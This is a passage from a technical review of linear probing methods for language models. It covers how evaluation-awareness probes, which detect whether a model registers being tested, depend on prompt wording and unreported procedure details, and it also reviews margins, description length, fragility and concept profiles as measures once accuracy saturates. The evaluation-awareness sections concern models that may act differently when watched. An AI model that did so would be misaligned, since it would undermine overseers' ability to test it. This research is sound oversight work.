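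Choosing a layer on separate data doesn't guarantee a good one. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) used validation data to choose layers 4 and 5 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B for two lie-detection probes, which then did little better than chance on most other tests. Always using the last layer would also avoid the bias, but it can lower the score. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), the best layer of two small models beat the last by 0.9 to 6.0 points of AUROC, except on data where every layer scored close to 1.

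Several layers often score nearly as well as the best one. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), the top three layers of each model differed by less than 0.015 on the paper's correlation measure. Choosing any of the three gives almost the same peak score, but such small differences make the position of the peak hard to determine.

### One method and 36 prompt pairings

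Chaudhary and colleagues reported that evaluation awareness rises with model size, while Manek found no such trend. Both used a mean-difference direction, which contrasts prompts that suggest a test with prompts that suggest ordinary use. The score is how far the AUROC along this direction lies from 0.5 at the best layer. The method does not specify how to word the prompts.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, varied only the prompt wording. Noël paired six ways of announcing an evaluation with six ways of describing ordinary use, and wrapped each of the 36 pairings around the same task texts. For each of four Qwen2.5 models, Noël built a direction from each pairing and scored it on the 400 test items used in the two earlier studies. The table shows three pairings with the same evaluation wording, in which the model is told that human supervisors are watching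 a trial.

| Deployment wording | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model serving requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

With the first wording, evaluation awareness seems to grow steadily with model size, but with the third, the smallest model has the highest score. Across all 36 pairings, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. It was positive in 21 pairings and negative in 15.

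Four models are very few for a correlation. If their scores were pure noise, every value between −1 and +1 would be equally likely, and 36 independent draws would typically range from about −0.95 to +0.95. The wide range is strong evidence against a stable trend with size, but it doesn't show that the wording is responsible. To test that, Noël split the test items in half at random 20 times and compared each pairing's slope on the two halves. The slopes correlated at 0.78, which implies about 0.87 for the full set of items, so each pairing has its own trend that largely holds on new items.

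The directions also depend on the wording. Two directions built from the same pairing but different task texts were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Directions built from different pairings had an average cosine of 0.37, which corresponds to an angle of about 68 degrees.

A reader could object that Noël chose unusually varied wordings, but a researcher might plausibly have written any of those in the table. Noël replies that the correlations from both earlier studies lie within the range of the 36. That is a weaker answer, because the range covers nearly every possible correlation.

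### How much of the score belongs to the model

Noël then used generalizability theory, a method from educational and psychological testing, to divide the variation in the scores among its sources. Some prompts raise or lower every model's score by the same amount, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Others affect models differently, and this interaction between prompt and model can change the ranking. In the table above, for example, replacing the agent wording with the everyday chat raises the smallest model's score by 0.072 and lowers the largest model's by 0.029. Test items can also affect scores in both ways.

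Differences between the models' average scores accounted for only 0.8% of the total variance. The models' ranking also varied between pairings. The smallest model ranked first under 11 pairings and the largest under 14, compared with about 9 each if the ranking were random.

The reliability of a comparison depends on the sources that can reorder the models. With $k$ pairings and $n$ blocks of test items, it is

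$$E\rho^2(k,n)=\frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{mw}^2}{k}+\dfrac{\sigma_{mi}^2}{n}+\dfrac{\sigma_{\text{res}}^2}{kn}}.$$

Here $\sigma_m^2$ is the variance between the models' long-run averages, $\sigma_{mw}^2$ is the variance from the interaction between model and pairing, $\sigma_{mi}^2$ is the variance from the interaction between model and items, and $\sigma_{\text{res}}^2$ is the remaining variance. A reliability of 1 means that new prompts and items would reproduce the differences between models exactly, and 0 means that the observed differences carry no information about the models. Researchers often aim for 0.8.

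If the variance between models is set to 1, Noël's results correspond to about 46 for the interaction with pairings, 3.4 for the interaction with items and 5 for the remainder. One pairing and one block of items, a quarter of the test set, give

$$\frac{1}{1+46+3.4+5}\approx0.018.$$

With one pairing and unlimited items, reliability rises only to 1/47, or 0.021, because the 46 remains in the denominator. With unlimited pairings and Noël's four blocks, it rises to $1/(1+3.4/4)$, or 0.54. Adding prompts therefore raises reliability far more than adding items, but even unlimited prompts would not bring it to 0.8 here without more items.

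Noël estimates that about nine pairings would be enough if the models differed as much as the published scores suggest. But across the four Qwen2.5 models, the published scores span 0.102, while the averages over all 36 pairings span only 0.023. The 36 pairings also provide less information than 36 independent ones would, because they reuse the same six wordings on each side. Allowing for this lowers the estimated reliability of the full design from 0.63 to 0.26.

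Unreported details of the procedure also had a large effect. Noël wrote twelve versions of the method that all fit the published descriptions but differed in details such as which layers to search and whether to drop blank tokens before averaging. The choice of version explained 27.5% of the variance in a design that included it, more than any other single source. At one point in the project, changing how the prompt file marked line breaks reversed the sign of a main result.

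### What the test items can show

The test items also differ in format. Those labelled as evaluation are artificial multiple-choice questions, while those labelled as deployment are real user requests. Noël trained a classifier on word counts alone, and it separated the two with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "would" pointed to evaluation, and "write" and "message" to deployment. A direction that tracks only the format of the text can therefore score well even if it has no connection to evaluation.

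To measure this effect, Noël built content-free directions. Manek's direction is the difference between the two members of a contrasting pair, averaged across pairs. Noël randomly flipped the signs of these differences before averaging, which removes what distinguishes evaluation from deployment but keeps the rest of the procedure. The resulting directions reached between 70% and 116% of Manek's published scores on the four Qwen2.5 models.

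Manek's released code contains two ways of presenting the prompts and doesn't show which one produced the published figures. Only one model scored at least two standard deviations above the content-free level under one of them, and two other models did under the other. Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.190, below the content-free averages of 0.220 and 0.203.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports AUROCs above 0.7 at the best layer for six newer models from four families. On Noël's test items, content-free directions for Qwen2.5 7B averaged 0.70 to 0.72. That average may be quite different for other prompts and models, so a score of 0.7 is hard to interpret without a control on the same prompts and model.

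### The two scaling studies re-examined

Noël could re-analyse both earlier studies because their score files were public. He could apply only one correction to *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, and the paper's main result held. The correction estimates how high the best layer would score by chance, given the effective number of independent layers in each model, which ranged from an estimated 4 to 44.5. Chance accounted for about 30% of a typical reported score but hardly increased with model size, so subtracting it lowered the correlation between score and size only from 0.60 to 0.56. The extra layers of larger models therefore did little to create the trend.

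A correlation of 0.56 across 15 models has a 95% interval from about 0.07 to 0.83, even if one treats the models as independent. Noël could not run the content-free control, which would have needed the original prompts and new runs of models with up to 70 billion parameters. The effect of prompt wording on this trend is also unknown. Chaudhary and colleagues tried three chat templates on GPT-OSS 20B and got much higher peaks with the default one, so formatting mattered for at least one model. Noël also found that two of the released score files seem to have their layers and items swapped, and the sign of a published trend depends on whether they are.

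The re-analysis is also relevant to the Qwen models that Chaudhary and colleagues left out. Some of the small ones had surprisingly high scores. If benchmark data in training were the cause, the small models should score higher regardless of prompt wording. In Noël's experiment, they scored higher under exactly half of the pairings. Prompt wording alone could have produced the pattern, though this doesn't rule out contamination.

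Manek had also reported that the best layer changes with model size. In Qwen2.5, the peak was about 96% of the way through the network for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and within the first 4% for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models. Manek suggested that larger models register an evaluation earlier in their processing.

Noël found that the position of the peak is too unstable to establish the shift. Resampling the test items moved the peak across 26% of the layers in the median case and 83% in the worst. The curve of AUROC against depth is nearly flat at the top, so a small change in the items can move the peak to a distant layer. Noël does not claim that the shift is absent. A jump from the last layers to the first few is much larger than the median range of 26%, so it may be real, but showing this would require the full spread of peak positions for each model instead of a single position.

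### How far the results carry

Noël's main figures come from four models of one family. The same experiment on two other families showed the same general pattern, but with very different numbers.

| Family | Models | Correlations with size | Share positive | Variance due to the model | Reliability with one pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.99 to +0.94 | 58% | 0.8% | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.62 to +0.999 | 67% | 3.2% | 0.067 |
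| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.84 to +0.995 | 83% | 13.1% | 0.263 |

The reliability for Qwen2.5 differs slightly from the earlier 0.018 because Noël recalculated it to match the other two. In every family, some pairings reverse the trend, but in OLMo-2 scores rise with size in five of the six pairings. A reliability of 0.263 is far too low for comparing models with one pairing, but it is about 20 times the value for Qwen2.5. With so few models per family, none of these figures is precise.

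Noël's directions also differ from most of the probes discussed so far because they come from one set of prompts and are applied to test items of another kind, without training on labels like those in the test. A logistic regression trained on part of the test items would almost certainly detect the difference in format. Since word counts alone reach 0.993, such probes would probably score near 1 on all four models and appear tied. The erratic rankings would disappear, but the scores would be no better a measure of evaluation awareness. Noël's percentages therefore do not apply directly to trained probes.

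Trained probes can still depend heavily on the prompts used in training. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained two logistic regression probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. She trained the first to distinguish benchmark questions from casual user requests, and the second on four kinds of text, including conversational evaluation prompts and user requests rewritten in benchmark format. The table shows the percentage of each kind of text that each probe classified as evaluation.

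| Training data | Benchmark questions | Conversational evaluation | Casual requests | Requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two kinds | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four kinds | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The first probe had learned to recognise the format of a benchmark, but its nearly perfect score on familiar kinds of text did not reveal this. The results were almost the same at every layer, so choosing a different layer would not have helped. The second probe did much better, but its test examples came from the same four sources as its training examples, so it may have learned to recognise the sources rather than what the evaluation prompts have in common.

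The position at which researchers read the activations can matter as much as the wording of the prompt. Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, grouped activations into clusters and measured how well these matched 28 emotion labels. On Llama 3.2 1B, the match was 0.171 using the last token and 0.045 using the average over the text. Across seven models, all read at the last token, the match varied only from 0.171 to 0.213. Changing the readout on one model therefore changed the match three times as much as changing the model did. These figures come from clustering, but the study also trained linear probes, whose F1 scores were close across the seven models, from 0.360 to 0.404. All the probes used the same prompt and readout, and a different prompt might have separated their scores.

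### Checking a comparison across prompts

The team with 600 annotated sentences could test this for its own probes by placing every sentence in several templates, such as "Read the following sentence" or "Here is a line from a letter", then refitting the probes and comparing the models again for each template. It could then use the reliability formula to see whether more templates or more test sentences would help more. Suppose the standard deviation is 2 points for the models' true accuracies and also 2 points for the interaction between model and template. With 120 test sentences, chance errors specific to each model add about 2.1 points. Ignoring the remainder term, the reliability is as follows.

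| | 120 test sentences | 600 test sentences |
|---|---|---|
| One template | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Ten templates | 0.45 | 0.75 |

In this case, extra templates and extra test sentences help equally, and neither is enough alone. Templates are easier to add because they need no new annotation. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on generalizability theory, examines how far a score carries over to other conditions that the researcher would find equally acceptable. A team that will only use its probe with one template can ignore the others, but a claim about what the models themselves make linearly accessible has to hold for all the templates that the team would have accepted.

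## Measures that still separate models when accuracy has saturated

When the probes on every model score close to 100%, adding more templates and test sentences does little to help rank the models. Plotting probe error on a logarithmic scale helps only while the probes still make errors. Several researchers have therefore proposed measures that take into account more than the number of correct answers.

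### Margins

Accuracy depends on which side of the probe's boundary each example falls, and ignores how far away it is. The signed distance is called the margin. For a probe with weights $w$ and offset $b$, it is

$$m_i=\frac{y_i\,(w\cdot h_i+b)}{\lVert w\rVert},$$

where $y_i$ is now +1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones. Accuracy is the share of examples with a positive margin.

Suppose the probes on two models each label all 120 test sentences correctly, and every margin is 1 on the first model and 3 on the second. Both probes have an accuracy and an AUROC of 1. If we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate of each activation, only the noise perpendicular to the boundary affects the prediction, so an example with margin $m_i$ stays on the correct side with probability $\Phi(m_i/\sigma)$.

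| Noise $\sigma$ | Accuracy, margins of 1 | Accuracy, margins of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 84% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 63% | 84% |
| 10 | 54% | 62% |

The second probe tolerates three times as much noise, although the two are identical by accuracy.

### Minimum description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its score. They imagine that Alice has the activations and labels for a dataset, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, a label that the probe gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to send, so labels that the probe predicts confidently and correctly take few bits. But Bob doesn't have the probe, and sending its weights would take bits too.

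The online code avoids sending the weights. Alice sends a first block of labels without any predictions, at one bit each if there are two classes. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block, and she uses the probe's predictions to encode the second block. They retrain on both blocks, encode the third, and continue to the end. With $K$ classes and blocks that end at labels $t_1<t_2<\dots<t_S$, the total length is

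$$L=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big),$$

where $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels.

Here is an invented example with 480 labels and two models.

| Labels sent | Labels the probe has seen | Bits per label, model A | Bits per label, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–60 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 61–120 | 60 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
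| 121–240 | 120 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 241–480 | 240 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Total bits | | 276 | 240 |

The probes perform equally well on the last block, so an ordinary comparison would probably show a tie. Model B's code is shorter because its probe learned faster. The method also tests the probes on every label after the first block, so it needs no separate test set.

Voita and Titov applied the code to ELMo, using small neural networks to predict parts of speech. Layers 1 and 2 had similar accuracies (97.5% and 97.3%), but encoding the labels took 96,000 bits with layer 1 and 115,000 with layer 2. With a different random seed, layer 2 was more accurate (97.48% against 97.38%), while the code lengths differed clearly for all five seeds. Code length was also better than accuracy at distinguishing real labels from random ones. On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on Hewitt and Liang's control task,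 which assigns each word a random label, than on real parts of speech (96.3% against 93.7%), but the random labels took 302,000 bits and the real ones 173,000.

Some of the extra contrast that code length shows over accuracy comes from the scale on which accuracy is reported. When Voita and Titov replaced ELMo's upper layers with random weights, accuracy at layer 1 fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, while the code length grew by about half. The same drop in accuracy means that the error rate nearly doubled, from 2.2% to 4.3%, so accuracy also reflected the change.

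They also tried a variational code, which sends the probe's weights explicitly, each only as precisely as needed. The two codes agree on large differences, but on two of seven tasks they rank layers 1 and 2 in opposite orders, although the paper reports that they agree. For naming the type of an entity, such as a place, the variational code takes 27,000 bits for layer 1 and 30,000 for layer 2, while the online code takes 27,000 for layer 1 and 26,000 for layer 2.

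The number of labels matters more than the choice of code. Whitney and colleagues computed online code lengths for the same three ELMo layers at two dataset sizes.

| Labels | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 461 | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| 474,838 | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |

With 461 labels, layers 0 and 1 had nearly the same loss. Code length separated them, but it favoured layer 0, which was by far the worst of the three layers with more data. A measure can thus break a tie and still favour the wrong representation, at least for anyone who expects to have more labels later. Surplus description length was proposed to address this problem.

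*Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) divides the length of a code without predictions by the online code length to compare datasets of different sizes. This gives a common scale, but the ratio still depends on dataset size. In the ELMo results, it rises about tenfold for layer 0 and twentyfold for layer 1 from the smaller sample to the larger. Code length also depends on the learning algorithm, as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes, so a different penalty on the weights can change the result.

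Code length is also subject to sampling error. In the invented example, if the two probes' code lengths for the same label typically differ by about one bit in either direction, the standard error of the 36-bit gap is about 20 bits, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The order of the examples adds further variation, which the team could reduce by averaging over many random orders.

### Fragility

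Reblitz-Richardson proposes fragility as a measure for probes whose accuracy has stopped changing. To measure it, Reblitz-Richardson trains a probe on clean activations, adds increasing random noise to the test activations, and records the critical noise, the lowest level tried at which accuracy falls below 0.6. A probe with low critical noise is fragile. For a fixed linear probe, the result depends only on the margins $m_i$, through the average of $\Phi(m_i/\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level and $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

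The main experiment followed OLMo-2 1B through the first 36,000 steps of training, using 240 pairs of sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Accuracy, averaged over the model's 16 layers, reached about 95% by step 4,000 and then stayed flat, but critical noise still fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000. At step 36,000, critical noise was about seven times as high in the late layers as in the early ones.

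In a revised version of the paper, Reblitz-Richardson found that most of this came from the size of the activations. They are about eight times as large in the late layers as in the early ones, so the same noise disturbs them much less there. After rescaling every layer to the same typical size, critical noise hardly changed between steps 4,000 and 36,000 (13.8 and 15.0), and the ratio of critical noise in late layers to that in early layers fell to about two. Even that difference may not be real, because rescaling does not equalise how the activations vary in different directions. On this model, critical noise therefore showed much less beyond the flat accuracy curve than the first analysis suggested.

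A second experiment compared three models that Reblitz-Richardson had fine-tuned from the same early copy of OLMo-2 1B.

| Fine-tuning text | Peak accuracy | Mean critical noise |
|---|---|---|
| Fables and fairy tales | 0.740 | 7.38 |
| Repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong" | 0.750 | 5.63 |
| Darwin's writings, as a control | 0.750 | 6.94 |

The model trained on repeated statements seems more fragile than the others, although its probe is just as accurate. But its activations were also about 10% smaller. When Reblitz-Richardson corrected for this and calculated critical noise directly from the margins, the value was 1.37 for this model and 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two. The models' order stayed the same, but the difference from the model trained on fables was only marginally significant, at 0.44 with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.91. That interval doesn't account for variation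 between repeated fine-tuning runs.

The claim of equal accuracy is even weaker. The test set appears to contain 96 sentences, 16 for each of six moral categories, so accuracies of 0.740 and 0.750 would correspond to 71 and 72 correct answers. If two probes disagree on 20% of the sentences, the margin of error on the difference in their accuracy is about ±9 points, so the models may well differ by several points.

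Such a difference could explain the whole gap in fragility. If the margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a probe with 70% accuracy falls to 60% at a noise level of 1.8, and one with 75% accuracy falls to 60% at 2.5, which is 36% higher. The corrected values for the other two models are 28% and 36% higher than for the one trained on repeated statements. The experiment also compares accuracy at the best layer with noise averaged over all layers, so differences in accuracy at the weaker layers could change the average noise level without changing the peak accuracy. Accuracy also peaked at around 75%, so it had not saturated.

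### Calibrated concept profiles

Saturation is much clearer in *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026), which examines how OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for programming, represents Python constructs such as the `for` loop or the function `len`. For each construct, one set of prompts used it normally, and in another set the same word appeared in a different role, for example inside a comment or as part of a name. Linear probes had to classify prompts by set, using the activations at that word. The table shows medians over 164 constructs.

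| Training so far | Probe accuracy | Probe margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.653 | 3.2 |
| 4.19 billion tokens | 0.998 | 13.8 |
| 83.9 billion tokens | 0.999 | 16.5 |
| 2,034 billion tokens | 0.999 | 14.8 |

On each of the three trained copies, 145 to 148 of the 164 constructs had an accuracy of at least 0.99, so accuracy can't rank the constructs or the copies. AUROC has the same problem, with a median of 1.000. The margin still varies, but it is a single number per construct, so it can't show which parts of the model are responsible.

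Wilam's alternative doesn't train a classifier. It reads the model's 147,456 neurons, the individual units inside its layers, and gives each one a number:

$$\pi_j=\mathbb{E}_{A}\!\left[\frac{x_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right]-\mathbb{E}_{B}\!\left[\frac{x_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right].$$

Here $x_j$ is the neuron's activation, $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of prompts, and $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation on ordinary code at the same kind of position. A value of 2 means that the neuron's response to the construct exceeds its response to the word alone by two of its usual standard deviations. The construct's profile is the list of all these values.

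To measure the noise in a profile, Wilam generates the prompts twice, with different names and surrounding code, and calculates the distance between the two resulting profiles. This distance is the unit for every other comparison. Late in training, long after probe accuracy had saturated, the profiles of neighbouring checkpoints typically differed by about three or four units.

Profiles also show how much constructs differ, which probes can't. In Python, `for` can start a loop or appear inside a shorter expression that builds a list. A probe separates these two roles almost perfectly from the first trained copy on. Wilam took the 5% of neurons that respond most strongly to each role and found that the two groups shared about a quarter of their neurons. The overlap would be 5% by chance, and it was 87% between two sets of prompts for the same role. These neurons also affect the model's predictions.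 For 14 of the 16 constructs tested, switching them off raised the model's loss by more than switching off an equal number of random neurons.

Profiles are of limited use, though, for separating different models that tie on accuracy. Neuron 500 in one model has no counterpart in a model of a different design, so their profiles can't be compared entry by entry. Even in two training runs of the same design, neurons with similar roles may have different numbers. Researchers can still compare summary figures, such as how concentrated each profile is.

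### Do these measures answer the same question?

Margins can widen without the activations carrying more information about the labels. If a model's activations all double in size, every margin and the raw critical noise double too, but the labels are no easier to predict. Dividing critical noise by the layer's typical activation size corrects for this, but makes the measure depend on activations that are irrelevant to the label. Suppose a layer has 1,000 activations, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the standard deviation of one irrelevant activation increases to 50. The layer's typical activation size rises by 87%, so the corrected critical noise falls by almost half, although the best linear probe can ignore that activation and remain exactly as accurate.

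Wilam's results show that the choice of unit can determine whether a response appears to weaken or strengthen during training. Between the first trained copy and the last, the size of the response to a `for` loop fell by 48% in raw activations but rose by 5% in units of each neuron's usual variation, because that variation had shrunk. Profiles also depend on the mix of prompts. Changing the proportions of features such as surrounding code typically moved a profile by 2.3 units, nearly as much as the change between neighbouring copies late in training.

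Code length is closer to the original question, because it measures prediction. But it also depends on how quickly a probe learns, which can differ between models with the same linearly accessible information.

The measures are still useful in practice. Reblitz-Richardson defends raw critical noise as a measure of practical sensitivity, and it would suit a team that has to run a probe on slightly distorted activations. Code length suits a team that has to pay for labels. But if two models tie on accuracy and differ in critical noise, they are still tied in linearly accessible information.

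### Harder test items

The other remedy is to keep accuracy as the measure but use a harder test. Reblitz-Richardson also built 200 pairs in which a mild word changes the moral meaning of the whole sentence, such as "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother today" and the same sentence with "humiliate" in place of "protect". A classifier that uses only individual words reaches an accuracy of 0.63 on these pairs, compared with 0.86 on the easier ones. At step 36,000, the probes averaged 0.77 on the harder pairs and 0.96 on the easier ones, so the harder pairs leave far more room for a better model to score higher.

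Using harder items also reduces the number of test labels needed to distinguish two models. Suppose model B's probe makes half as many errors as model A's, and half of B's errors are on items that A also gets wrong. If the error rates are 1% for A and 0.5% for B, detecting the difference with 80% power takes about 3,100 test examples. If harder items raise the error rates to 20% and 10%, about 155 are enough. This reduction assumes that B still makes half as many errors as A on the harder items, which may not be true if those items require something different.

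Harder tasks don't always separate models. Telling apart the two roles of `for` was meant to be harder, but the probes saturated on it too. Accuracy on the harder moral pairs also levelled off, close to the 0.77 that probes reached on a separate grammar test. Reblitz-Richardson can't tell whether the limit comes from the model or from the probe, which averages activations over all tokens and so loses much of the word-order information. If several models all stopped at 0.77, the three explanations for a shared peak would apply again. Items also don't help if they are hard only because wrong labels have lowered the maximum accuracy a probe can reach.

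Small test sets also make it harder to distinguish models. The harder moral dataset has only 40 test pairs, and accuracy on it varied by about 3 points between random splits, so it could not reveal a small difference between models. Wu and Wei's minimal-pair safety datasets, which did separate models of very different sizes, have both difficult contrasts and 36,000 test examples.
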